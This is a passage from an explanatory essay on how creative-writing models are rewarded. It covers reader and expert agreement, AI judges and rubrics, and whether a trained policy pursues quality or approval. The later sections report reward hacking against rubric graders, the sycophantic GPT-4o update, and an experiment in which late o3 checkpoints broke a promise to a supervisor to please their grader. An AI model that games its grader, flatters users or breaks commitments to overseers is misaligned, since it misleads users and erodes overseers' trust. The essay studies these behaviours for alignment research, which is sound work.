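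After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI, and general readers still did so by a wider margin. The trained readers' 58% preference for the AI is less certain than the published margin of error suggests, because that margin accounts for each reader giving many verdicts but not for several readers judging the same pair. These readers agreed so often that three verdicts on a pair carry little more information than one. Each AI passage appeared in three pairs, so the whole result rests on 30 AI passages. The AI won most verdicts on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but that count combines both groups, and general readers supplied seven eighths of the verdicts.

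The task also favored the AI models. Writers who are good at developing their own voice may be poor mimics, and passages this short show little about how well a writer handles plot. GPT-4o also corrected the fine-tuned models' grammar and awkward phrasing before the judging. The experiment is better evidence about how the two groups judge prose than about whether AI writes better than people.

### How a divided group can have a clear preference

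General readers agreed with one another barely more often than chance predicts, yet as a group they clearly preferred the AI's prose. Both can be true because kappa measures agreement beyond chance, while the win rate measures how often readers pick the AI. If each reader rolled a ten-sided die for every pair and picked the AI passage on any roll from 1 to 7, the AI would win about 70% of verdicts, and a few thousand verdicts would be enough to distinguish that from an even split. Two readers would give the same verdict on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58%, of pairs. Chance predicts exactly that much agreement between people who each pick the AI 70% of the time, so kappa would be 0.

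More generally, let $p_i$ be the share of readers who would choose the AI passage in pair $i$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these shares. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}$$

Kappa is high only if nearly all readers prefer the AI passage in some pairs and nearly all prefer the human passage in the others. For general readers judging the quality of prompted prose, a kappa of 0.08 implies that the share preferring the AI passage averaged 57% and typically varied by about 14 percentage points from pair to pair. These readers leaned toward the AI passage in most pairs but agreed little about which pairs were exceptions.

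If judges often disagree but slightly favor one style, a reward model trained on their labels would mostly learn that shared preference, because the disagreements average out. Low agreement among judges therefore doesn't prevent a policy from drifting toward that style.

By contrast, the trained readers judging fine-tuned prose had a modest overall preference, but their kappa of 0.67 implies that all three picked the same passage in about three quarters of the pairs. Some of these shared favorites were written by the AI and some by people.

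If we treat kappa as the correlation between two readers, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that one trained reader's verdict on the quality of prompted prose is about as reliable as the average verdict of eight general readers. The researchers paid trained readers \$7.50 per verdict on quality and general readers about \$15 an hour. If a general reader takes five minutes to compare two passages and explain the choice, eight verdicts cost \$10, so the trained reader is slightly cheaper for the same reliability. But even a very large panel of general readers might disagree with the trained readers.

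### What each group noticed

An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were less likely to choose a prompted passage if the detector rated it more machine-like, but general readers were not. The researchers estimate that clichés account for 16% of the effect on trained readers. Clichés and two other features of style together account for about 25%, so most of the effect is unexplained.

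*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analyzed the written reasons that 28 trained writers and 131 general readers gave for their judgments. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. The writers gave longer reasons, averaging 126 words to the general readers' 79, and quoted particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view and whether an image fitted the theme or was only decoration.

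The way the question was asked may have encouraged some of this. Readers judging quality saw instructions to consider coherence, effectiveness and fluency, which was defined as "natural and smooth writing", so general readers who praised a passage for flowing well were partly repeating the instructions. Everyone also had to justify their choices, and the jam experiment suggests that this can push people toward qualities that are easy to describe. But the trained readers worked under the same conditions and still looked for other things.

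Some of the reasons experts give can be checked, like the iron and leather that Hume's tasters detected in a barrel of wine. Two trained readers compared versions of a scene in the style of Annie Ernaux, in which a girl and her father eat at a restaurant among richer people. In one version, the narrator remarks, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was." The other spells out that she looks working-class and feels out of place. Both readers, working separately, objected that the second version explained too much. Anyone can check this objection by rereading the two versions, which is what Cavell asked of a critic.

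But "show, don't tell" is also among the best-known rules of American writing programs, so the two readers may have been applying the same lesson. Some of the writers raised this worry. One told Chakrabarty and Dhillon that MFA students arrive having read the same books, and another compared AI's uniform voice to the uniformity that the programs encourage. The study doesn't show whether the experts perceived quality more sharply or had learned the same preferences, because almost all of them had the same kind of schooling. A study of editors, critics and writers who never took a degree would test this better.

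### When the writers found out

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the 28 writers took part in hour-long interviews. The researchers sent each of them 15 pairs of passages in advance. In ten of the pairs, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to another person's.

Many were shaken. One had expected to be able to tell which passages were AI-generated, and was horrified to learn that AI had written them entirely. Another, who had been proud of an imitation of Roxane Gay, began to doubt their own command of language. A third was more disappointed that they had picked AI writing themselves than that others had, because "you want to always be picking the person". Some reconsidered how they had judged. One decided that they had looked mainly for readability, and might have passed over newer writing for something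 easier to read. Others came to see the value of writing in the work of doing it, which one called "a way of seeing or a way of thinking".

Some of these second thoughts may be corrections. A judge who realizes that she has been rewarding smoothness has found a real weakness in her judging, and Hume's practiced judges presumably improve in this way. The second thoughts may also be excuses, since the writers changed their standards only after learning that a machine had met them. The experiments on choice blindness show how easily people supply reasons after the fact. The writers also saw only comparisons that AI had won, which made it look stronger than it had been.

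The interviews raise the possibility that expert labels reward polish the experts would reject on reflection. If so, developers who train on those labels will reproduce a standard that the experts do not hold.

### Experts who cannot state their standards

One remedy might be to ask experts directly for their standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether having an expert's stated standards helps a model imitate that expert. The nine experts, three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry, had scored business proposals that AI systems wrote from patents. Business proposals are very different from fiction, but the experts had to judge qualities such as innovativeness, which nobody can look up.

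Each expert filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria and their reasons for some example scores. Lin and colleagues used the answers and a few of the expert's scores to alter a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, through model editing, which changes selected parts of a model to insert particular knowledge. They then counted how often the model gave exactly the same score as the expert on other proposals.

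With only the expert's background, the edited models matched the experts 29% of the time on average. Adding the stated criteria lowered this to 26%, and adding the reasoning as well lowered it to 24%. The criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left one unchanged and helped one. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 32% to 18%. Ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of each expert's actual scores reached 33%, so those scores were more useful for imitating the experts than their stated criteria and reasoning.

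Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgment is tacit, meaning people can exercise it without being able to explain it. They add that the experts filled in the questionnaire after scoring, so the criteria they gave may have been rationalizations. The method could also be the problem. Researchers designed model editing mainly to change facts, such as who holds an office, and it may work poorly with a page of criteria, especially in a model this small. A stronger model might simply read the criteria and apply them.

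Accuracy also depended on what the experts were judging. Across experts and numbers of edits, it averaged 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing would do better than 4% on any scale of ten points or fewer, so the model must have been consistently wrong, perhaps by rating nearly everything as more innovative than the experts did. If that carries over to fiction, a model's judgment may be a poorer substitute for an expert's on originality than on any other quality.

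The experts' judgments also changed over time. When they rescored some proposals after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by just one point, with 37.5% rising and 25% falling. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they could come from as few as eight scores. The trained readers in the fiction experiment never judged the same pair twice, so their high kappa does not measure how consistent each reader was over time.

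### Choosing the judges

Trained readers may also help catch devices that please a judge once but become tiresome when a policy repeats them. Someone who has read hundreds of manuscripts has already met such a device many times and may mark it down on sight. Hume's demand for practice and comparison is useful here because an experienced reader can react to a single story partly as one of many similar stories. General readers might come to react the same way after reading enough AI fiction.

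Developers still have to decide whose taste to serve, and the makeup of a dataset can determine this by accident. The experiment on prompted prose collected 450 verdicts on quality from trained readers and 2,850 from general readers. The pooled verdicts favor the AI 53% of the time, so a reward model trained on all of them would lean toward prose that trained readers rejected nearly three times in four. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the AI's share to 42%, with no change in the passages or the readers' opinions.

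How much weight experts' judgment should get depends partly on what the system is for. A parent who asks for a bedtime story wants one the child will enjoy, so an MFA graduate's opinion matters little. The case for experts is stronger if the aim is writing that people will still value after they have read much more of it. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson asked in 2002 why anyone who is happy with ordinary fiction should care what Hume's ideal judges enjoy. He answered that such judges can lead us to more rewarding experiences than we would find for ourselves.

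That is partly a claim about general readers, and researchers could test it. They could have general readers choose between two passages, show them a trained reader's reasons for preferring one, and ask them to compare the passages again some weeks later. A second group would need to see equally confident reasons for preferring the other passage, because people often follow advice whether or not it is good. If only the trained reader's real reasons had a lasting effect, that would suggest they had helped people notice something in the writing. If both sets of reasons worked equally well, the experiment would show only that readers are easy to persuade.

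## Do rubrics and AI judges give a more stable target?

General readers and experts can want different things from the same story, and neither group is fully consistent. For a steadier target, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of qualities to reward, and have an AI judge check every story against it. The rubric's wording stays the same however many stories the policy writes.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

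Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual recipe. For each prompt, a person or another AI model writes several criteria and gives each a weight $w_k$, positive for things the output should do and negative for things it should avoid. An AI judge reads the output and marks each criterion, with $g_k = 1$ if it holds and 0 if it does not. The reward is

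$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a rubric for a ghost story gives 5 points if the ghost changes what the characters do, 3 points for a detail of smell or touch, and 2 points if the narrator doesn't state the moral. A story that lacks only the detail of smell or touch earns $(5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7$. If the policy adds a sentence about the smell of damp wool, the reward rises to 1, whether or not the sentence improves the story.

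Some versions skip the separate marks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Rubrics as Rewards (Anisha Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), in which the judge can read the whole rubric and return one score between 0 and 1.

An AI judge can also compare outputs instead of scoring them. In *UniCreative* (2026), the judge writes criteria suited to the request and uses them to choose between two outputs. A hard prompt does not lower the reward, since both outputs answer the same prompt. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each output, so *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversion from Writing-Zero (Ruipeng Jia and colleagues, 2025). The policy writes a group of stories for one prompt, and the program picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares every other story with the reference, and each gets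 +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

A story that would beat three quarters of the others gets +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, so its reward averages 0.5. In general, a story that would beat a share $w$ of the others averages $2w - 1$. The method therefore ranks stories by average win rate, which is the Borda count again, with an AI judge's verdicts as the votes.

### Asking an AI judge again

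AI judges can also give different verdicts on the same material, because language models choose words partly at random. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models each judge the same material three times with identical instructions. On a set of chatbot conversations, where the options were A, B or a tie, the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Two of its runs therefore matched, on average, at most 74% of the time. That is close to the 68% rate at which people agreed with themselves when they compared assistant responses three days apart, although the tasks differ.

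The obvious fix is to turn off the judge's randomness. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that this lowers accuracy, but in their test on factual errors in summaries, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than it typically varies between runs. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

Changing the wording of the instructions has a larger effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on five versions of each set of instructions. For example, one version used "understandable" where another used "clear and easy to comprehend". With randomness almost off, repeating the same version gave a kappa of 0.89. Between versions, kappa fell to 0.24 on the overall measure and averaged 0.40 in a breakdown by task. The judges were more consistent on whether an answer was correct or supported by evidence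 than on more subjective questions. On the overall quality of a conversation, kappa was 0.26. Ten human annotators using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

Some of the drop may be reasonable, because the versions don't mean exactly the same thing. People who compared them rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100, and a response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend. A judge that was slightly stricter under one wording would change many yes-or-no answers but still rank the responses in the same order. Training on comparisons would then suffer less than these kappas suggest.

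Developers normally use one wording of the judge's prompt throughout training, so the wording's effects do not average out as random errors do. The judge will look stable because nobody tries other wordings, and the policy will adapt to whatever that wording favors. Subasic and colleagues found that combining verdicts from several wordings made the results much steadier.

An AI judge can also give nearly the same scores every time and still judge quality poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small open models scored each of 300 answers out of 100, three times. One model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine people's ratings. The other model repeated its score for 92.3% of the answers and had a correlation of 0.340. The more consistent model also rated the answers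 23 points too high on average.

People's ratings in Tiwari's study correlated with one another at 0.967, far higher than in the research on paintings or poems. A very weak model had written the answers, and many questions were about facts or mathematics, so bad answers were probably easy to spot. The two AI judges are small, and stronger ones would do better, but these two missed differences that people found obvious.

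### 1,800 pairs of texts

Researchers test a judge of open-ended quality by comparing its choices with people's. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. The paper screened out factual and grammatical errors and describes the pairs as matched for length, so that a judge would have to choose on originality, style and emotional effect. Guessing would match people's choices 50% of the time. Four standard reward models averaged 52.7% and fourteen prompted AI judges averaged 53.9%, while a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%.

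The last figure is the best single result from three such models, and it covers only English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two scored between 50.3% and 62.6% across both languages. The average of all six results, the measure the paper uses for the standard models, is about 65%. One of the weaker models is from the same family and the same size as the best one but started from a different language model. It scored 56.8% in English, 25 points lower, so written reasoning alone cannot explain the best model's lead.

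The 52.7% is also uncertain. Two of the four standard models have identical English results in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the other. One is a small model built for mathematics, and the other is a general model almost four times as large, so one set of results may be a copying error.

How the designers chose the pairs affects what the test measures. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators favored the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. The agreement requirement is weak, since annotators who scored at random would meet it on about 63% of pairs. The required gap is stricter, but it removes close calls. In English, the winners averaged 2.9, near the level for publishable work, and the losers averaged 1.6, between "formulaic" and "competent". A high score therefore means that a model can reproduce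 the clearer verdicts of a small group (four people for English). It provides little evidence of how well the model judges stories that divide readers.

The length matching also failed, at least on average. The preferred English texts had 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a model that favors long texts could have gained an advantage. The paper emphasizes how unevenly models perform across genres, citing one that scored 18% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it contained only eleven pairs and that the model chose correctly on two of them.

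### Does writing out the reasoning help?

On the Reddit stories that Fein and colleagues collected, written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The two results appear to conflict, and Li and colleagues' work helps explain why. They had professional screenwriters choose between two continuations of a story for more than 4,000 pairs. They then tested several kinds of reward model on 500 other pairs. At the largest model size, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model scored 54.1% and one that reasoned first scored 68.3%.

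| Labels in the test | Training of the standard reward models | Standard | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 43,827 pairs from the same forum | 78% | 72% |
| Screenwriters' choices | Screenwriters' labels and AI labels | 54% | 68% |
| Trained annotators' scores | Other data, including mathematics | 53% | 65% (best 82%) |

The average results with reasoning range only from 65% to 72%. Results for standard reward models vary much more, and are good only where the models had tens of thousands of examples of the same kind of label. A standard reward model has to learn what its judges like from the labels alone. With enough labels, it can also learn preferences that nobody would mention in an explanation, such as forum users' fondness for a particular kind of joke. A model that reasons in words can use what it has already learned about criticism, which helps when labels are scarce.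 This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tests differ in many other ways.

How a model learns to reason also matters. Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, which scored 70% as a judge on the same test. Their model scored 72%, barely better, which suggests that it had learned GPT-4.1's preferences along with its explanations. Li and colleagues also began with imitation, using explanations by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept only about 1,400 that led to the screenwriters' verdict regardless of which story came first. Their largest model then scored 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gained another five points through reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model whenever its final choice matched the label, whatever reasons it gave.

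Other evidence doesn't point to a general benefit from reasoning. Among the prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench, reasoning models did no better than the rest. *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found that reasoning did not meaningfully improve AI judges' agreement with people about the creativity of images. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that answer without reasoning first had an advantage when used as the reward for creative writing training. But it measured quality with another trained evaluator that also answers without reasoning, and the paper acknowledges that this similarity may account for part of the advantage. The policy's style became more uniform with both kinds of judge.

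Even when reasoning makes an AI judge more accurate, the reasons it writes may not be the real basis for its choice. Experts' accounts of their criteria were a poor guide to their scores, and a model trained on correct verdicts can likewise reach them without explaining them accurately.

### One story in four

Picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two. *StoryAlign* introduced StoryRMB, a set of 1,133 prompts, each with one preferred story and three rejected ones. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best existing model, GPT-4o, was right 66.3% of the time. Under an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to four options, that is roughly equivalent to beating any one rival 86% of the time, so it is a stronger result than 66.3% would be on pairs. Several specialized reward models did worse than guessing, including one at 14.9%, so their scores favored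 the rejected stories.

The labeling process somewhat favors AI judges. Four language models first scored the AI-written stories. Where they broadly agreed, a person checked their majority choice before it became the label. People chose from scratch only where the models strongly disagreed. A checker may accept a reasonable choice even if she would have picked another story herself, so part of GPT-4o's score may reflect agreement with other AI models.

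For some prompts, readers preferred a story written by a person over ones written by AI. Existing models did markedly worse on these prompts, apparently because they favored AI writing. One possible reason is a preference for predictable text, which the small judges showed slightly. If a developer used such a model as the judge, training would push the policy away from the human stories that readers preferred.

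*StoryAlign* trained its own reward model on about 100,000 pairs, and the model reached 75.0%. It also did better on the human stories. But in about 30,000 of those training pairs, the preferred story was written by a person and the other was a version that an AI had deliberately made worse, so the model may have learned to recognize human prose in addition to good prose. A separate test is more convincing because it included no human stories. People ranked 16 AI stories for each prompt, and the new model's pick ranked above those of five other reward models in 68% to 75% of cases.

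### Winning by the rubric

A judge that does well on a fixed set of stories may still fail once a model is trained on its scores. Mahmoud and colleagues studied this with medical and science questions, where rubrics should work better than they do for fiction. They trained a small model against rubrics, using either a weak or a strong AI judge to mark the criteria. As a check, three leading models also marked the same answers, but their marks weren't used in training.

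With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the three checkers' scores leveled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the weak judge newly credited the policy with meeting, the share that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The weak judge gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without making it, or merely stayed on topic. The strong judge made these kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often, and its share of wrongly credited criteria did not grow.

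However, the rubric remained flawed even with a better judge. The three checkers compared a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

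Mahmoud and colleagues point to the rubrics' weighting, in which about 90% of the total went to criteria that an answer could meet by including something, such as a fact or a warning. Less than 9% depended on avoiding something or getting something right. A rubric's author can list what a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might become bloated or misleading. The policy learned to include more, and its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

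The researchers have not shown that this imbalance caused the decline, since they did not train on a rebalanced rubric. They also used AI judges for the overall comparisons, and these have their own biases. But the same three models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so differences between judges cannot explain the conflict.

Fiction seems at least as vulnerable. A rubric can give points for sensory detail, a surprising image and an emotional change, and a policy can put all three in every paragraph. The jar of laughter would score well. The rubric lacks a criterion for how much of each is enough, which depends on the story.

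Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to notice when training has stopped helping. They let the policy see the rubric while it writes, then measure the probability it assigns to the same answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns the rubric. With the weak judge, it peaked at about the same time as the checkers' marks, while the training reward kept rising. However, the method measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it could not have detected that the rubric itself was rewarding the wrong things.

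### Changing the rubric during training

If a policy learns to exploit a fixed rubric, a developer can keep changing the rubric. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds a penalty whenever a new exploit appears. In creative writing, it added the first at training step 10, for characters who exchange dramatic but contradictory lines, such as "I want to die" and "You are dead." It added penalties for garbled text at step 15 and for characters who lecture on philosophy at step 55. These penalties supply the kind of criteria that ordinary rubrics lack, but only after the policy has started to misbehave in a way that a person or system can recognize.

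Rubric Curriculum RL, a method from Motwani and colleagues, introduces its criteria on a schedule. It relies on the idea that recognizing a good story is easier than writing one. When the researchers had a model write several stories and choose the best, a stronger AI judge usually preferred that story to one from a single attempt. This suggested that a model could supervise its own training.

The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compares every pair on one criterion, such as plot. A story's reward is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training adds a second criterion after 100 steps, then a third, and so on up to 13. The newest criterion always gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

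The researchers chose the 100-step interval based on an experiment in which they trained on one criterion at a time. Scores on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding a new criterion at that point is meant to keep the early gains and avoid the later decline.

Training on a fixed rubric with absolute scores stalled at a win rate of about 55% to 65% against the original model. The new method reached about 75% after 1,300 steps. Three professional annotators, each judging 500 pairs, preferred its stories 70.5% of the time. They were unanimous on 70.8% of pairs (an implied kappa of about 0.53), so people could see the differences.

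Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing stories rather than from the schedule. On one test of fiction, comparisons reached 73.9% with the schedule and 69.6% with the full rubric from the start, while absolute scores with the schedule reached 55.7%. With comparisons, a policy cannot reach the maximum and stop learning, because its stories always compete with one another. But this also fixes the average reward at exactly one half, so a developer needs an outside judge to tell whether the stories are improving.

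The schedule did more to preserve variety. With it, the policy kept 93% of its original entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, compared with 73% under the fixed rubric. But the Olmo 3 stories showed that varied wording can go with a narrower range of stories.

The outside judges disagreed about how much the writing had improved. On a second test, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Opus preferred them 59.2% of the time. When Claude scored each story against a rubric instead of comparing it with another story, the trained model averaged slightly lower than the original, at 40.0 against 40.8.

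The order of the criteria also seems to matter. Motwani and colleagues tried three other orders and describe performance as strong with all of them, but on that second test the win rates over the original model were 51%, 62% and 72%. Training with the same judge and the same 13 criteria could therefore produce a clear improvement or almost none, depending on the order of the criteria.

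## Does the trained model pursue quality or approval?

Even if the judge never made a mistake, we would not know what the policy had learned to aim at. The policy may be disposed to write well, to write what readers approve of, or to write what its grader scores highly. (A grader is whatever assigns the score in training, such as a reward model or an AI judge.) All three dispositions lead to the same story on most prompts, but they lead to different stories when readers like something that makes a story worse, or when the grader makes a mistake that no reader would.

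We can describe the difference without assuming a language model has wishes. A policy pursues approval if new information about what readers approve of would change its writing. It pursues a high score if new information about the grader would change its writing. A policy that simply writes well would write mostly the same way after receiving either kind of information.

### Three aims, nearly the same labels

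The argument for concern is that all three dispositions fit nearly the same preference labels, and unstable labels make the few differences harder to detect. If so, the data do not determine which disposition the policy acquires, and good stories are weak evidence that it pursues quality.

Rewards carry very little information about why they were given. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models training by how often each action is rewarded in each situation, and points out that this frequency doesn't show who evaluates the agent or by what criteria. The three dispositions are also not the only candidates. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible.

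But the labels favor approval over quality. Each label records a judge's choice, so when the better story and the more popular story differ, the label favors the popular one unless the judge makes a mistake. The policy's reward has a similar bias because it is the grader's score. A policy that writes well loses reward when the grader scores a worse story higher, but a policy that correctly predicts what the grader will score highly, and writes that, does not. Any tendency to write well in those cases has to come from somewhere else, mainly from the starting model.

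Noise in the labels makes quality and approval harder to tell apart. Suppose quality and approval favor different winners in 5% of pairs. If judges make no errors, approval predicts every label and quality predicts 95% of them. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, approval predicts 80% and quality 77%. If two fifths are wrong, approval predicts 60% and quality 59%, and distinguishing the two takes about ten times as many labels as when a fifth are wrong.

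Noise affects the grader differently, because a standard reward model gives the same story the same score every time, including any quirk it learned from noisy labels. If chance errors in the labels led it to add 0.1 points for rain, every rainy story earns the extra 0.1. The grader is then a consistent target that noise has moved further from what readers like. Under direct preference optimization, the policy learns from the noisy labels themselves.

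### The update that users liked

Approval and quality came apart in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. (Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear.)

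OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It trusted the users' reactions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on April 25, and OpenAI began to reverse it on April 28. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

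OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and because several changes shipped together, nobody can say how much the thumbs ratings contributed. User feedback also helped end the episode, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend before withdrawing the update. So the conflict was partly between users' approval of a single reply and their approval after more use. OpenAI could also appeal to a written standard, its Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. A developer who suspects that readers are rewarding the wrong kind of ghost story would find it much harder to write a standard for ghost stories.

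The case does not show what the model was aiming at. Flattery earned more reward and became more common, which would happen whether the model was pursuing users' approval or had just acquired a habit of flattering them.

### Habits that travel with reward

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training spreads traits that the reward does not target. Let $s$ measure how strongly an output shows some trait, let $T$ be the average of $s$ over the policy's outputs, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes an output's probability. For any trait that depends only on the prompt and the output,

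$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A form of the equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection also applies to training. Suppose half of a policy's stories end with a twist. If a training step makes each of those stories 10% more likely and every other story 10% less likely, the covariance between having a twist and the relative change in likelihood is 0.05, and the share of twist endings rises from 50% to 55%. The equation doesn't explain why stories with twists received higher rewards. The twist may have pleased the grader, or it may have appeared mostly in stories that were better for other reasons.

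Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned a reward. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right during training, then gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions. When the training suggestions had been right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong one.

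This result goes further than the argument about labels, because here the data favored the intended disposition. The grader was never wrong, and a model that always did the arithmetic would have received full reward. Training still produced deference, presumably because copying a letter is easier for such a small model than multiplying. Training can reinforce a disposition that isn't the best fit to the rewards, as long as it earns more reward than what the model would otherwise do. In fiction, adding a striking image may likewise be easier than fixing a plot.

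### What the starting model already knows

The best reply is that post-training builds a goal from concepts the base model already has. The base model has learned from novels, reviews, writing advice and arguments about overrated books, so it may represent good writing as distinct from popular writing, and post-training may only need to draw on that concept. This would help explain why Ziegler and colleagues needed only about 5,000 human comparisons to produce continuations that people clearly preferred.

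The covariance equation partly supports the reply. If attempts to write well and attempts to please the grader earn equal rewards, selection favors neither, and their starting proportions should persist. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how a model's properties before reinforcement learning affect what the training reinforces, including a "rich-get-richer" effect.

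However, a small difference in scores can erase a head start. Suppose 99% of a starting model's stories come from attempts to write well and 1% from attempts to please the grader, and the second kind scores 0.2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy raises the second kind's share from 1% to 36%. With a 0.4-point difference, the share rises to 97%. Base models have also learned from exam guides, contest tips and advice about what editors buy, so their concept of pleasing a judge may be as rich as their concept of writing well.

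An OpenAI study found that reinforcement learning aimed at a few traits, such as truthfulness, improved a model's results on several alignment benchmarks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this result with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, which also improved in areas the training had not covered. Other models they trained improved much less, which they attribute mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

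Training may have produced the successful result by calling up a general concept of good conduct, or by teaching the model to do whatever such tests reward. Similarly, a policy trained on ghost stories might write better sonnets because it pursues quality or because it pursues approval. If the policy kept writing well after learning that its grader rewards worse writing, that would be better evidence that it pursues quality.

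### Two copies with opposite information

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues built a test of this kind for coding (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, 2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

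That transcript is hand-picked. Putting the grader's wishes in the prompt is also an unreliable way to measure reward-seeking, because a capable model may recognize the test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, includes a case where a model favored users over the grader because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

The researchers therefore put the information into the model through training. They generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and other documents about what different parties prefer, and fine-tuned two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. For a feature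 $f$, a grader $G$ and a rival party $D$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points toward the grader's preference. A model that followed its users' preferences instead would have a negative gap.

The preferences of the users and the grader must conflict so that a model that serves its users behaves differently from one that serves its grader. If a model learned only that the grader likes comprehensions and then used more of them, it might have inferred that users like them too. Ordinary tests also can't distinguish the two kinds of model when users and the grader want the same thing.

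Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader over each of three alternatives, which were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The gaps between pairs of those alternatives changed comparatively little, so later versions had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

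A further experiment set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for a coding task. These are the shares of trials in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late version looked more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so testing only that condition would have given a misleadingly good impression.

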